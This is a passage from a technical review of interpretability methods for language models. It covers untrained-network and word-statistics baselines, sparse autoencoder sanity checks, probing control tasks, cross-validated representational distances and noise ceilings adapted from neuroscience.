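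These tests measure what a probe can extract, which is weak evidence about distances. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) used untrained networks as a baseline for the geometry itself. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, five on simple English stories and the rest on Python, C, assembly or machine code. For a set of English sentences, Parra correlated the distances between a model's activations with the distances between people's brain responses. The correlation peaked at 0.14 for the models trained on English and never exceeded 0.07 for those trained on code, which is about the level of the untrained networks. Without this baseline, the effect of training would have looked about twice as large.

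The code models are a useful extra control because they test whether training on any data is enough. On one set of sentences, training on code was not enough, but on two other datasets the models trained on machine code had the highest correlation with the brain.

Parra's comparison of distances included only two untrained networks, so it is purely descriptive. A related analysis, which fitted a linear map from activations to brain responses, included three. In that analysis, every English model scored higher than every untrained one, with averages of 0.122 and 0.064, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.145). Future studies could easily include dozens of untrained networks because there is no training to run.

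### What the tests of sparse autoencoders show

Much of the recent debate about random baselines concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn directions called latents. To score a latent automatically, one language model reads text that activates it and writes a description, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of Pythia. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, interpretability scores were similar for both versions. The scores fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a word had a new random vector. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers.

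One explanation is that latents responding to a single word are easy to describe, and random networks preserve word identity. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained networks the latents became less specific to single tokens in later layers, while in randomised networks they mostly stayed specific. The SAEs therefore learned different kinds of latents in the two kinds of network, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

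Another possible reason is that the input is already a sparse mixture, x = Dz, where z lists the few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A random matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same active features in new directions. An SAE can then recover features that the network never learned. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation applies to transformers.

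*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), similarly compares trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B at layer 10. Probes applied directly to the activations were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the untrained one. These probes did not use an SAE, so their accuracy reflects the information in the network itself. If chance is 50%, the untrained network accounts for 34 of the trained network's 44 points above chance, though training still cut the error rate from 16% to 6%. SAEs on the trained model were significantly better than those on the untrained model at isolating concepts in single latents, but only slightly better on automated interpretability.

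Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent its direction. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a less strict version, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

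The best scores among these baselines were 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 on editing. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others intact. However, the best probing and editing scores come from different baselines, as the results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B show.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
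|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on everything. Across all models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

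The softer baseline is also less random than it seems. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, which is about 29 standard deviations above chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The good editing score may therefore reflect learning within the permitted range, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any decoder direction.

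Korznikov and colleagues ran all the comparisons with frozen SAEs on activations from trained networks, so their results concern the metrics and do not show that trained networks lack meaningful geometry. The interpretability scores of Heap and colleagues also concern the metrics. These results still matter for researchers who treat the angles between SAE directions as relations between concepts, because good scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found the directions the network uses. In a test on artificial activations with known features, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions.

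### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed randomising the task instead of the network. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word appears. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A control task differs from the shuffled labels in the study of short-term and long-term preferences, where accuracy fell to 50%, because the same words appear in training and testing with the same random tags. A probe can therefore succeed by memorising words. If it does nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, its accuracy on the real task may also come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy on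 parts of speech.

The argument assumes that only the probe can learn the control task, but the activations also help because they contain the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that its other experiments suggested learns little by itself, yet the method reached 74% on a control task, compared with 94% on the real one. Under the usual interpretation, these scores would make it the least selective probe in the study. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that a control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

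High selectivity does not prove learning, because an untrained network can also produce it. The untrained network's activations retain some trace of neighbouring words, and a preceding "the" helps predict that a word is a noun but not its random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, nevertheless takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". A control task tests the probe, so it can't replace an untrained network as a baseline.

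Testing the probe on new words checks more directly for memorisation. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2020 study in which a probe used BERT's activations to predict whether one word names a category containing the other, as with "animal" and "dog". The probe was over 90% accurate when only the category word was new, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new.

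### Rings and maps from word counts

Static word vectors can show how much of a geometry comes from simple word statistics. Methods such as word2vec assign each word one fixed vector, based only on which words appear near each other. Untrained networks cannot serve this purpose, because networks learn those statistics during training.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such vectors form rings and maps. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. If the words were independent, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The deviation from independence is

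M(i, j) = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

The entry of M for a pair of words is 0 if the words are independent, about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as chance predicts, and about −0.67 if they appear together half as often. The principal components of the word vectors approximately match the leading eigenvectors of M.

In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how many months apart they are. For example, January and February appear together about as often as November and December. The components of M for the months are therefore roughly waves, as they were for the items on a ring in the previous section. The first two components place the months on a ring in calendar order, even though the method uses no information about the calendar beyond these counts.

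The theory also predicts the size of the finer structure. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance around the year, the components that complete n waves per year have variance proportional to 1/(1 + (πσn)²), where σ is the distance, in half-years, over which co-occurrence declines. With σ = 1, the main ring has 3.7 times as much variance as the next pair of components, and that pair bends the ring out of its plane. For years in a timeline, a similar calculation gives a curve with ripples. For places, the theory explains why a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude. Karkada and colleagues found that the predictions matched both word vectors from Wikipedia and internal activations of large language models.

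In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) examined the names of the months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The distance between two months explained 87% of the variance in how often they appeared together. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the actual word vectors, compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled. The shuffled value is well above zero because the method rotates the prediction to fit the data before comparing them.

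Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries. Word vectors for the chords in Bach's chorales form the circle of fifths, matching the prediction with a cosine of 0.98. The prediction also fits a neural network trained on chords, with a cosine of 0.91, but this is weaker evidence because the theory's inputs came from the network's own activations rather than from chord counts.

Large language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere resembling the sky. In their most surprising example, Storan and colleagues produced a rough version of this sphere from word counts in four old astronomy books, with an average cosine of 0.55 to the true positions. They chose star guides, which presumably mention neighbouring objects together more often than most text does.

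### Using word statistics as a baseline

As a baseline, we can run the same analysis on static word vectors and report both scores. If the vectors form an equally good ring, the ring in the language model is not evidence of anything beyond word statistics. Ideally, the vectors should be trained on the same text as the language model, since a small corpus would make the baseline too weak.

Static vectors sometimes do better than BERT's activations. Cao and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which "coach" should be closer to "bus" than to "bicycle" when each word is placed in the same sentence about travelling to the airport. BERT's activations passed in fewer than half the cases, and static vectors in more than half. BERT may have relied too heavily on the surrounding sentence, which was the same for all three words. In another study in their review, models like BERT did better than static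 vectors at reconstructing a hierarchy of word categories.

Word statistics are hard to remove from training text, which makes it difficult to test whether a shape survives without them. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the months still formed a ring in word vectors with a moderate number of dimensions. The months remain linked through the many other words that vary with the time of year, such as "snow", which appears near January and February, and "beach", which appears near July and August. A baseline that uses only the counts between pairs of months will therefore underestimate what word statistics can produce.

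A better approach is to use cases where the statistics of ordinary text predict the wrong answer. *Context Is King* does this with prompts that scramble the calendar, since no corpus would place the weekdays in ten arbitrary orders. Gemma-31B's strong match to the imposed orders must therefore depend on the prompt. The prompt has word statistics of its own, since it lists the days in the new order, but a static vector for "Monday" couldn't change with them.

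### Artefact or learned concept

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when word statistics fully account for a shape. Sceptics see the shape as a by-product. A simple table of counts produces the same ring, and few people would say the table has a concept of the calendar. The ring follows from a symmetry in the data, whether or not the model can use the ring, so sceptics think a paper overclaims if it presents the ring as evidence of understanding.

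The opposing view comes from distributional semantics, which the linguist Zellig Harris set out in 1954. This theory holds that a word's contexts determine its meaning. Text about January resembles text about February because the months have similar weather and fall close together in the year. Karkada and colleagues model this as a hidden variable, the time of year, that influences many words at once. In this model, word co-occurrence counts are evidence about the real calendar, and learning them is one way to learn the concept.

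One result from Parra supports this view. Parra replaced every content word in the English stories with a made-up word, using the same replacement each time a word appeared. This changes only the words' form and preserves how they occur together. The models predicted brain responses about as well after the replacement (0.115) as before (0.107), though with only three models per condition, a small effect could go unnoticed.

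Cao and colleagues see possible evidence against the theory that context is enough to learn meaning. They studied six relations between words in several kinds of language model and found that the models represent some much more clearly than others. Directional relations, like the one between "dog" and "animal", occupied fairly distinct regions, while symmetric ones such as synonymy were less clear. They argue that if context were enough, we might expect the models to capture all the relations well. But a weak result could also come from the probe or from limited training, so it is not strong evidence against the theory.

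Much of the disagreement is about the word "artefact", which fairly describes a shape that also appears in an untrained network or in random points. A ring that comes from word statistics is different because the model learned it from the text, and it would change if people wrote about the months differently. The ring alone doesn't show that the model learned anything about the calendar beyond which words go together, but a ring with such simple origins can still be useful to the model. Experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed activations on the weekday and month circles suggest that models use them for calendar arithmetic, which word counts alone do not solve.

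## Cross-validated distances between concepts

The null models described so far use the measured distances between concepts without correcting for sampling error. A concept centroid is an average over a limited number of prompts, so it differs from the concept's true position by a random error. These errors make concepts look further apart than they are, some more than others. Neuroscientists remove this bias by estimating the difference between two concepts twice, from separate data, and multiplying the two estimates.

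### How noise inflates a distance

Let a and b be the true centroids of two concepts, meaning the averages over every prompt we might have used. We estimate them from n₁ and n₂ prompts and get a + e₁ and b + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors. The estimated squared distance is

‖a − b‖² + 2(a − b)·(e₁ − e₂) + ‖e₁ − e₂‖².

The middle term is zero on average, but the last term is a square and can't be negative. If activations vary across prompts with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, an average over n prompts has an error variance of σ²/n per dimension. The estimate therefore exceeds the true squared distance by an average of

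dσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The table shows the result for two concepts with no true difference, with d = 4,096 and σ = 1.

| Prompts for the first concept | Prompts for the second concept | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 819 |
| 10 | 100 | 451 |
| 100 | 100 | 82 |

Suppose a researcher collects sentences from ordinary text and finds 100 for each of four common emotions but only 10 for each of four rare ones. Even if the model represented all eight identically, the common emotions would form a tight cluster with the rare ones scattered around it. The pattern would also look reliable, because with independent noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between the means of two rare emotions would be about 819 and vary by only about 18 from sample to sample. Shuffling the names doesn't solve the problem, because the names come with different numbers of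 prompts and so are not exchangeable. The four common emotions would still form the tightest of the 70 possible groups of four, giving p = 1/70.

Using the same number of prompts for every concept solves only part of the problem. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (Bendou, Gripon and colleagues, 2022) derives the bias without assuming equal variances. With k examples per class, the bias is the sum of both classes' variances over all dimensions, divided by k. A concept whose activations vary more from prompt to prompt will therefore seem further from everything else. "May" is also a verb and a first name, so its activations could well vary more than those of "October".

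If the bias is the same for every pair, it doesn't change the expected order of the distances, so a rank correlation with a template is mostly unaffected. But it does change the shape of the arrangement. With ten prompts per concept, squared distances of 100 and 200 become 919 and 1,019, so their ratio falls from 2 to 1.1. Each centroid's error is nearly orthogonal to all the others, so noise pushes any arrangement towards a regular simplex and makes a flat ring look less flat.

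This bias matters more in a language model when the noise is large relative to the true distance. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) computed concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, from 20 examples of a concept and 20 of a contrasting one. With σ = 1, noise alone would give such a vector a squared length of 410. We can estimate the bias in real models from data in *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), which computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, by subtracting the average activation over stories about one from the average over stories about the other. Two vectors for the same pair, computed from separate sets of eight stories per side, had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. If the noise in the two sets is independent, this cosine is roughly the share of the squared length that is not due to noise, so noise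 more than doubled the squared distance between opposites. With 128 stories per side, noise added 8% to 10%, and with 500 it added less than 1%.

### When the design of the experiment looks like structure

Errors can also be correlated between concepts, and these correlations can produce groups. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, analyzed brain scans of people doing a decision task with 16 states. The rules of the task made some states often follow others, which divided the states into three categories. Standard RSA of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, grouped the states by these categories. When Cai and colleagues replaced the recordings with random noise, the same analysis gave almost the same result. The structure from noise explained 84% of the variance in the similarities from the real data.

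The groups came from the timing of the task. The blood-flow response that a scanner measures lasts more than 12 seconds, so the responses to successive states overlap. Researchers separate them by regression, which leaves related errors in the estimates for states that often occur close together. If B is the covariance matrix of these errors, the bias in the squared distance between conditions i and j is, for each voxel,

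B(i, i) + B(j, j) − 2B(i, j).

The first two terms correspond to σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₂ in the formula for prompts. The third makes two conditions look closer together if their errors are positively correlated.

Distances between concepts in a language model can be biased unevenly when only some of the concepts share prompt templates. Suppose 80% of the variance across prompts comes from the template and is the same for every day of the week. If Monday to Friday all appear in the same ten templates, that part cancels when we subtract one centroid from another, and the bias falls from 819 to 164. If Saturday and Sunday appear in ten other templates, their distances to the weekdays keep the full bias of 819. The model will then seem to separate weekdays from the weekend even if it doesn't. The simplest precaution is to put every concept into every template.

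In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) tested how much correlated errors bias a comparison between hypotheses. They simulated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between the errors of neighbouring conditions, and compared how well two groupings fitted the data. The grouping that put neighbours together fitted better in about 77% of simulations with ordinary distances, but in only half with cross-validated distances.

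### Multiplying two independent estimates

To cross-validate a distance, we divide the prompts into separate sets, called folds, each of which includes every concept. Let δ = a − b be the true difference between two concepts. Two folds give the estimates δ + ε₁ and δ + ε₂, and the cross-validated squared distance is their dot product. Its expected value is

E[(δ + ε₁)·(δ + ε₂)] = ‖δ‖² + δ·E[ε₁] + δ·E[ε₂] + E[ε₁·ε₂] = ‖δ‖².

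The last three terms are zero because the errors average zero and are independent of each other. With M folds, we average over all pairs of different folds:

(1 / (M(M − 1))) Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ δ̂ₘ·δ̂ₙ,

where δ̂ₘ is the difference estimated from fold m. The ordinary distance uses the same products plus those of each fold with itself, and these extra products cause all of the bias. Something similar happened with the nested word categories in Gemma, where random words produced a right angle because each word vector's product with itself appeared in the averages.

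Bendou and colleagues instead estimate the bias from the spread of the examples and subtract it. This also removes the bias if the two concepts have independent prompts. If their prompts share templates, part of the error cancels in the difference between the concepts, so the correction subtracts too much. Cross-validation avoids this problem and lets us keep related prompts in the same fold.

The crossnobis distance also takes into account how the noise is distributed over the dimensions. Its name is short for "cross-validated Mahalanobis", after a standard distance that rescales data by their covariance. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, give a formula equivalent to

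(1 / (dM(M − 1))) Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ δ̂ₘᵀ C⁻¹ δ̂ₙ,

where C is the noise covariance. Dividing by d makes the values comparable between layers or brain regions of different sizes. The formula is closely related to classification. C⁻¹δ̂ₘ is the direction that a linear discriminant classifier would learn from fold m, and the product with δ̂ₙ measures how far apart the two concepts lie along that direction in fold n.

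### Negative distances and a testable zero

Unlike a real distance, a cross-validated distance can be negative. If two concepts have the same true centroid, the estimates are spread symmetrically around zero, as Schütt and colleagues note, so about half of them should be negative. With ten prompts per concept in two folds of five, the earlier example gives estimates with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 26, instead of a mean of 819. Replacing the negative values with zero would raise the mean to about 10, restoring part of the bias. A strongly negative value is a warning that the difference between the concepts reverses from one fold to the other.

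Zero now means "no difference", so we can test whether two concepts differ. If they are interchangeable, swapping their names within a fold doesn't change the probability of the data. Each swap reverses the sign of δ̂ₘ, so we can compare the observed distance with its values under all combinations of swaps. Swapping in every fold at once leaves the distance unchanged, so there are 2^(M−1) distinct combinations. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/16 with five folds and 1/32 with six. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is unreliable here. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Centered Kernel Distance* for an unbiased distance between two whole networks. The same argument applies here because both estimators are averages over pairs of different samples.

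With many concepts and few prompts for each, a test of a single pair has little power. Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, therefore average the cross-validated distance over all pairs. In their comparison, tests that accounted for the noise covariance were substantially more powerful than the popular method of subtracting the average distance between repetitions of the same item from the average distance between different items. Unlike the average cross-validated distance, the popular measure is also sensitive to some items being more variable than others.

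For many pairs of concepts in a language model, a true distance of zero is implausible. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are different tokens, so their activations differ even in an untrained network. Testing for a nonzero distance is more useful for concepts that a text expresses indirectly, such as honesty. A meaningful zero also lets us compare ratios of distances, such as whether opposite months are three times as far apart as neighbouring months. We can't check this with a correlation between dissimilarity matrices, because adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change the correlation.

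### Whitening the noise

The matrix C describes how activations vary around their concept's centroid. To estimate it, we subtract the centroid from each activation and pool the residuals across all concepts. Rescaling by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of dimensions that vary a lot between prompts for the same concept, and of groups of dimensions that vary together. Whitening by the unembedding covariance instead rescales by the spread of the whole vocabulary.

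The estimated covariance matrix usually has no inverse. Twelve months with 20 prompts each give 228 independent deviations from the centroids, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which tracks how concepts separate from layer to layer, does not use the Mahalanobis distance for this reason and instead divides the distance between centroids by the spread within each class. This adjusts the scale but does not remove the noise bias.

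Neuroscientists solve the problem by shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix that keeps only its diagonal:

C̃ = h diag(C) + (1 − h)C.

With h = 1, we rescale each dimension separately and ignore the correlations. Diedrichsen and colleagues (2016) recommend values of about 0.4 for functional MRI. These values may not suit activations, but we can use standard methods to choose the amount of shrinkage from the data. A poor choice changes the relative weight of the dimensions but doesn't reintroduce the bias, as long as errors in C̃ are unrelated to errors in the centroids.

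The case for whitening is weaker in networks than in brains. Much of the noise in a brain scan comes from the scanner and the body, so removing its influence brings us closer to the neural activity. In a network, the "noise" is the effect of the surrounding text, and later layers receive it too. Whitened distances measure how well a linear classifier could tell two concepts apart across contexts. They don't describe how the centroids are arranged in the activations that the next layer receives, because whitening can turn a ring into an ellipse or vice versa. The cross-validated distance without whitening is therefore the better default for claims about shape.

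### Comparing whole matrices of distances

Cross-validated distances that share a concept still vary together. If all centroids are equally noisy, Monday's error accounts for half of the error variance in both the Monday–Tuesday and the Monday–Wednesday difference, so the errors of the two differences have a correlation of 0.5. Distances involve squares, so if the true distances are also zero, the two estimated distances have a correlation of 0.5², or 0.25. Distances that have no concept in common are uncorrelated.

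The effect adds up over a whole matrix. Seven weekdays give 21 distances, and the average of these is their most variable combination. Patterns in which one day moves away from all the others have half that variance, and the 14 most precisely measured patterns have one seventh of it. An ordinary correlation weights all these patterns equally.

Diedrichsen and colleagues (2020) correct for this with the whitened unbiased cosine similarity. If d̃ is the list of cross-validated distances, m the template and V the covariance matrix of the distance errors, the score is

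d̃ᵀV⁻¹m / √((d̃ᵀV⁻¹d̃)(mᵀV⁻¹m)).

V is calculated as if all the true distances were zero, so it doesn't need to be estimated from the distances themselves. In simulations based on three brain-imaging experiments, the measure identified the correct hypothesis almost as often as the theoretical optimum. Its advantage over the unwhitened version grew with the number of conditions. If we instead use ordinary distances with equal noise, the formula becomes linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure for comparing two networks.

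Unlike a correlation, the score does not subtract the average distance, so almost any template with positive distances scores well above zero. For example, seven equidistant points would score 0.68 with whitening and 0.93 without it against a template that counts steps between days of the week arranged in a ring. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each template's score with that of a baseline template in which all distances are equal.

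Whitening the distances does not change the p-value when we test a single ring and the centroids are equally noisy. Each day of the week in the ring template has the same average distance to the others, so the template has no component along the patterns in which one day moves away from the rest. Whitening therefore leaves the order of the observed and shuffled scores unchanged. It does matter when we compare competing templates, such as a ring and a division into working days and weekend.

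### What the folds should be

The proof that cross-validated distances are unbiased assumes that errors are independent across folds. In functional MRI, a fold is usually a separate scanner run, and Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte require each fold to contain at least one measurement of every condition. For a language model, whether the errors are independent depends on which prompts we want the result to cover.

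Suppose every sentence uses one template, such as "Anna moved the meeting to Monday", and only the name and the day vary. The difference between two days is then δ + t, where t is the template's effect on that difference. If we split the sentences at random, both folds contain t, so the cross-validated distance approaches ‖δ + t‖² rather than ‖δ‖² as we add names. If these effects have 5% of the variance assumed in the earlier example, they add about 410 to the squared distance on average, half as much as the noise from ten independent prompts. Mixing four templates in both folds reduces the excess to about 102. Giving each fold its own templates removes it, because the template effects are then independent across folds.

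The folds should therefore be separate templates, or separate source texts when the prompts come from natural writing. Sentences from one article share a topic and an author, so they belong in the same fold. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of demographic groups in Mistral 7B, describes each group with four templates that would work as folds (third person, first person, a structured profile, and a question with an answer). It computes cosine distances within each template and for the average over templates, and reports disagreement between templates as a sign of fragility.

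Other researchers already split their data in this way to test classifiers. *Beyond Language* (2026) trains a classifier to identify concepts in one surface form and tests it on another. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write stories in five languages and ten genres, then left out one language, genre or author model at a time. A vector computed from the remaining stories almost always ranked a left-out story about the concept above one about its opposite (the median probability was at least 0.993 in every model they tested). The same splits would give cross-validated distances with no new data.

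Cross-validation can't remove a nuisance effect that repeats in every fold. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, computed crossnobis distances from electrical brain recordings of people looking at photographs of streets. Everyone saw the photographs in the same two blocks, so any difference between the blocks recurred in all three folds. A template that only separated the blocks correlated at 0.22 with the neural distances. After Tan and Deng subtracted each block's average within each fold, the correlation fell to −0.01. The same problem would arise in a language model if some concepts always appeared in questions and others in statements.

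### Cosines and right angles

Many interpretability papers measure cosines, for which cross-validation works less well. The cosine between two centroids is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If the concepts have independent prompts, noise doesn't bias the dot product, but it makes both centroids longer, which pulls the cosine towards zero. For two concept vectors that each have a squared length of 400 and a true cosine of 0.8, the noise from the earlier example would give a measured cosine of about 0.73 with 100 prompts per concept and 0.40 with ten.

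Cai and colleagues point out that even when the two vectors come from different folds, the lengths in the denominator are too large, so the method underestimates similarity. It can make a condition look more similar to another condition than to itself. We can cross-validate the lengths too, by using the dot product of a concept's centroids from two folds as its squared length. But a ratio of unbiased estimates is still biased. The result can exceed 1, and it is undefined if one of the squared lengths is negative. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA, which is also a normalised score, has no unbiased estimator.

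We can test whether two vectors are orthogonal without computing the cosine ratio. Orthogonal vectors have a dot product of zero, so it is enough to estimate the dot product from separate folds and test whether it differs from zero. This is safer than reporting a small cosine, because noisy data produce small cosines whatever the true angle. A non-significant result may still come from having too few prompts, so a claim of orthogonality also needs a confidence interval that excludes angles far from 90 degrees.

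### Whether networks need it

Few language-model researchers seem to use cross-validated distances, and most published dissimilarity matrices use plain cosine, correlation or Euclidean distances. Tan and Deng used crossnobis distances for the brain recordings but correlation distance for the vision models.

Omitting cross-validation is often harmless. A vision model always gives the same activation for the same photograph, so there is no noise to remove. There is also none in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), which compares activations for individual sentences, or in Gemma's unembedding vectors, which are fixed weights. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) averages over only four sentences for each number, but it uses the same four for every number and compares distances by rank. Its bias is probably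 similar for all pairs and so has little effect on the ranks.

When prompts are easy to generate, the simplest solution is to use more of them. If T is the variance across prompts summed over all dimensions, and D² is the smallest squared distance of interest, the bias is below 10% when each concept has more than 20T/D² independent prompts. In the example with T = 4,096, a squared distance of 400 requires about 205 prompts per concept. A thousand sentences from one template don't meet this requirement because they aren't independent. Cross-validation is most valuable when good prompts are scarce, when their number differs between concepts, or when the claim depends on ratios or on a distance being zero.

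Cross-validation adds variance to the distance estimates. The part of the variance that comes from noise alone grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), where M is the number of folds. This factor is 2 for two folds but only 1.11 for ten. In the 2020 simulations with correlated errors, cross-validated distances were less accurate than ordinary ones with two folds but more accurate with any larger number. When the errors were independent and the hypotheses differed only in how they grouped the conditions, ordinary distances always did slightly better.

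Schütt and colleagues provide an open-source Python toolbox for RSA that makes it easy to compute ordinary and cross-validated distances from the same activations. If the two distance matrices agree after we split the prompts by template, the ordinary distances are good enough. If they differ mainly for the concepts with the fewest prompts, the apparent structure is probably due to sampling.

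## Noise ceilings and the reliability of measured geometry

Cross-validation removes the bias from a measured distance but leaves its random error. This error lowers the correlation between the measured distances and any prediction of them, even a correct one. A low correlation can mean that the prediction is wrong or that the measurements are noisy. To tell these apart, neuroscientists estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the measurements.

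### Two bounds on the best possible score

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) defines the noise ceiling for experiments in which several people see the same stimuli. Each person contributes one dissimilarity matrix, and a model's score is its average correlation with these matrices. The true matrix is unknown, so the method estimates upper and lower bounds on the score that matrix would get.

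For the upper bound, we average all the subjects' matrices and correlate each subject's matrix with the average. If we first convert the distances to ranks, no matrix has a higher average Spearman correlation with the subjects' matrices, so no model can exceed this bound. The true matrix would score lower, because the average also fits the subjects' noise. For the lower bound, we correlate each subject's matrix with the average of the other subjects' matrices. That average is still noisy, so the true matrix should score higher.

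Suppose the subjects share one true geometry and have independent noise, so that the matrices of any two subjects have a correlation of r. The true matrix then scores about √r, and with n subjects the bounds are roughly

upper = √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

lower = r √((n − 1) / (1 + (n − 2)r)).

| Subjects | Lower bound, true ceiling 0.50 | Upper bound, true ceiling 0.50 | Upper bound, pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
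| 5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

With pure noise from n subjects, the lower bound is zero but the upper bound is 1/√n, because each subject's matrix makes up one nth of the average. Tan and Deng saw this in their recordings of 61 people looking at street photographs. Before a photograph appeared, when brain activity could not depend on it, the upper bound averaged 0.128, which is 1/√61, and the lower bound was 0.000. They therefore compare models with the lower bound, which was 0.193 once the photographs were visible. The best vision model scored 0.098, or 51% of that bound.

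Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and for better measurements if it reaches a ceiling far below 1. A model that reaches the ceiling can't be rejected with these data, but that doesn't prove it right.

The noise ceiling measures how well subjects agree, whatever the reason. In Tan and Deng's study, the lower bound of the ceiling was 0.281. It fell by almost a third when they removed the difference between the two blocks of photographs, so that part of the agreement came from the schedule of the experiment.

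The bounds also assume that a model makes one prediction for everyone, as in RSA. Many studies instead fit a separate linear map from the network to each person's brain, which can capture features specific to that person. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that the "upper bound" can then be too low. In their simulations of subjects with different brains, it fell below the true ceiling at about eight subjects. When only a lower bound is available, they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by the bound and capped at 1.

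### Correcting for unreliable measurements

Another approach is to estimate what the correlation would have been without noise. We divide the subjects into two halves, average the matrices within each half, and correlate the two averages. This correlation is the split-half reliability. If the true distances have variance S and the average over all subjects has noise variance N, each half has noise variance 2N, so the correlation is S/(S + 2N). The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the full average:

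r(full) = 2r(half) / (1 + r(half)) = S / (S + N).

A perfect model would correlate at √r(full) with the measured average. Dividing an observed correlation by this value corrects it for attenuation, the weakening that noise causes.

In Tan and Deng's data, the split-half reliability was 0.578, which gives 0.732 for the full sample. Their best vision model had a correlation of 0.390 with the average matrix, which becomes 0.390/√0.732, or 0.456, when corrected for reliability. The square of this is 0.21, so the model accounts for about a fifth of the reliable variance. The 51% figure is higher because it comes from dividing by a lower bound.

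The same model scores 0.098 against individual participants and 0.390 against their average, so each score needs its own ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates two ceilings, one for agreement between a typical rater and the other raters and one for a model that predicts the average rating perfectly.

Reliability limits the variance a model can explain, so the highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability, a point for which Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 paper. Treating the reliability itself as the limit is a common mistake. For example, *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares language models with human data on word meaning, reports ceilings of 0.909 for abstract words and 0.968 for concrete ones. These are the correlations to expect between two equally large panels of raters. A noise-free model could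 reach 0.95 and 0.98.

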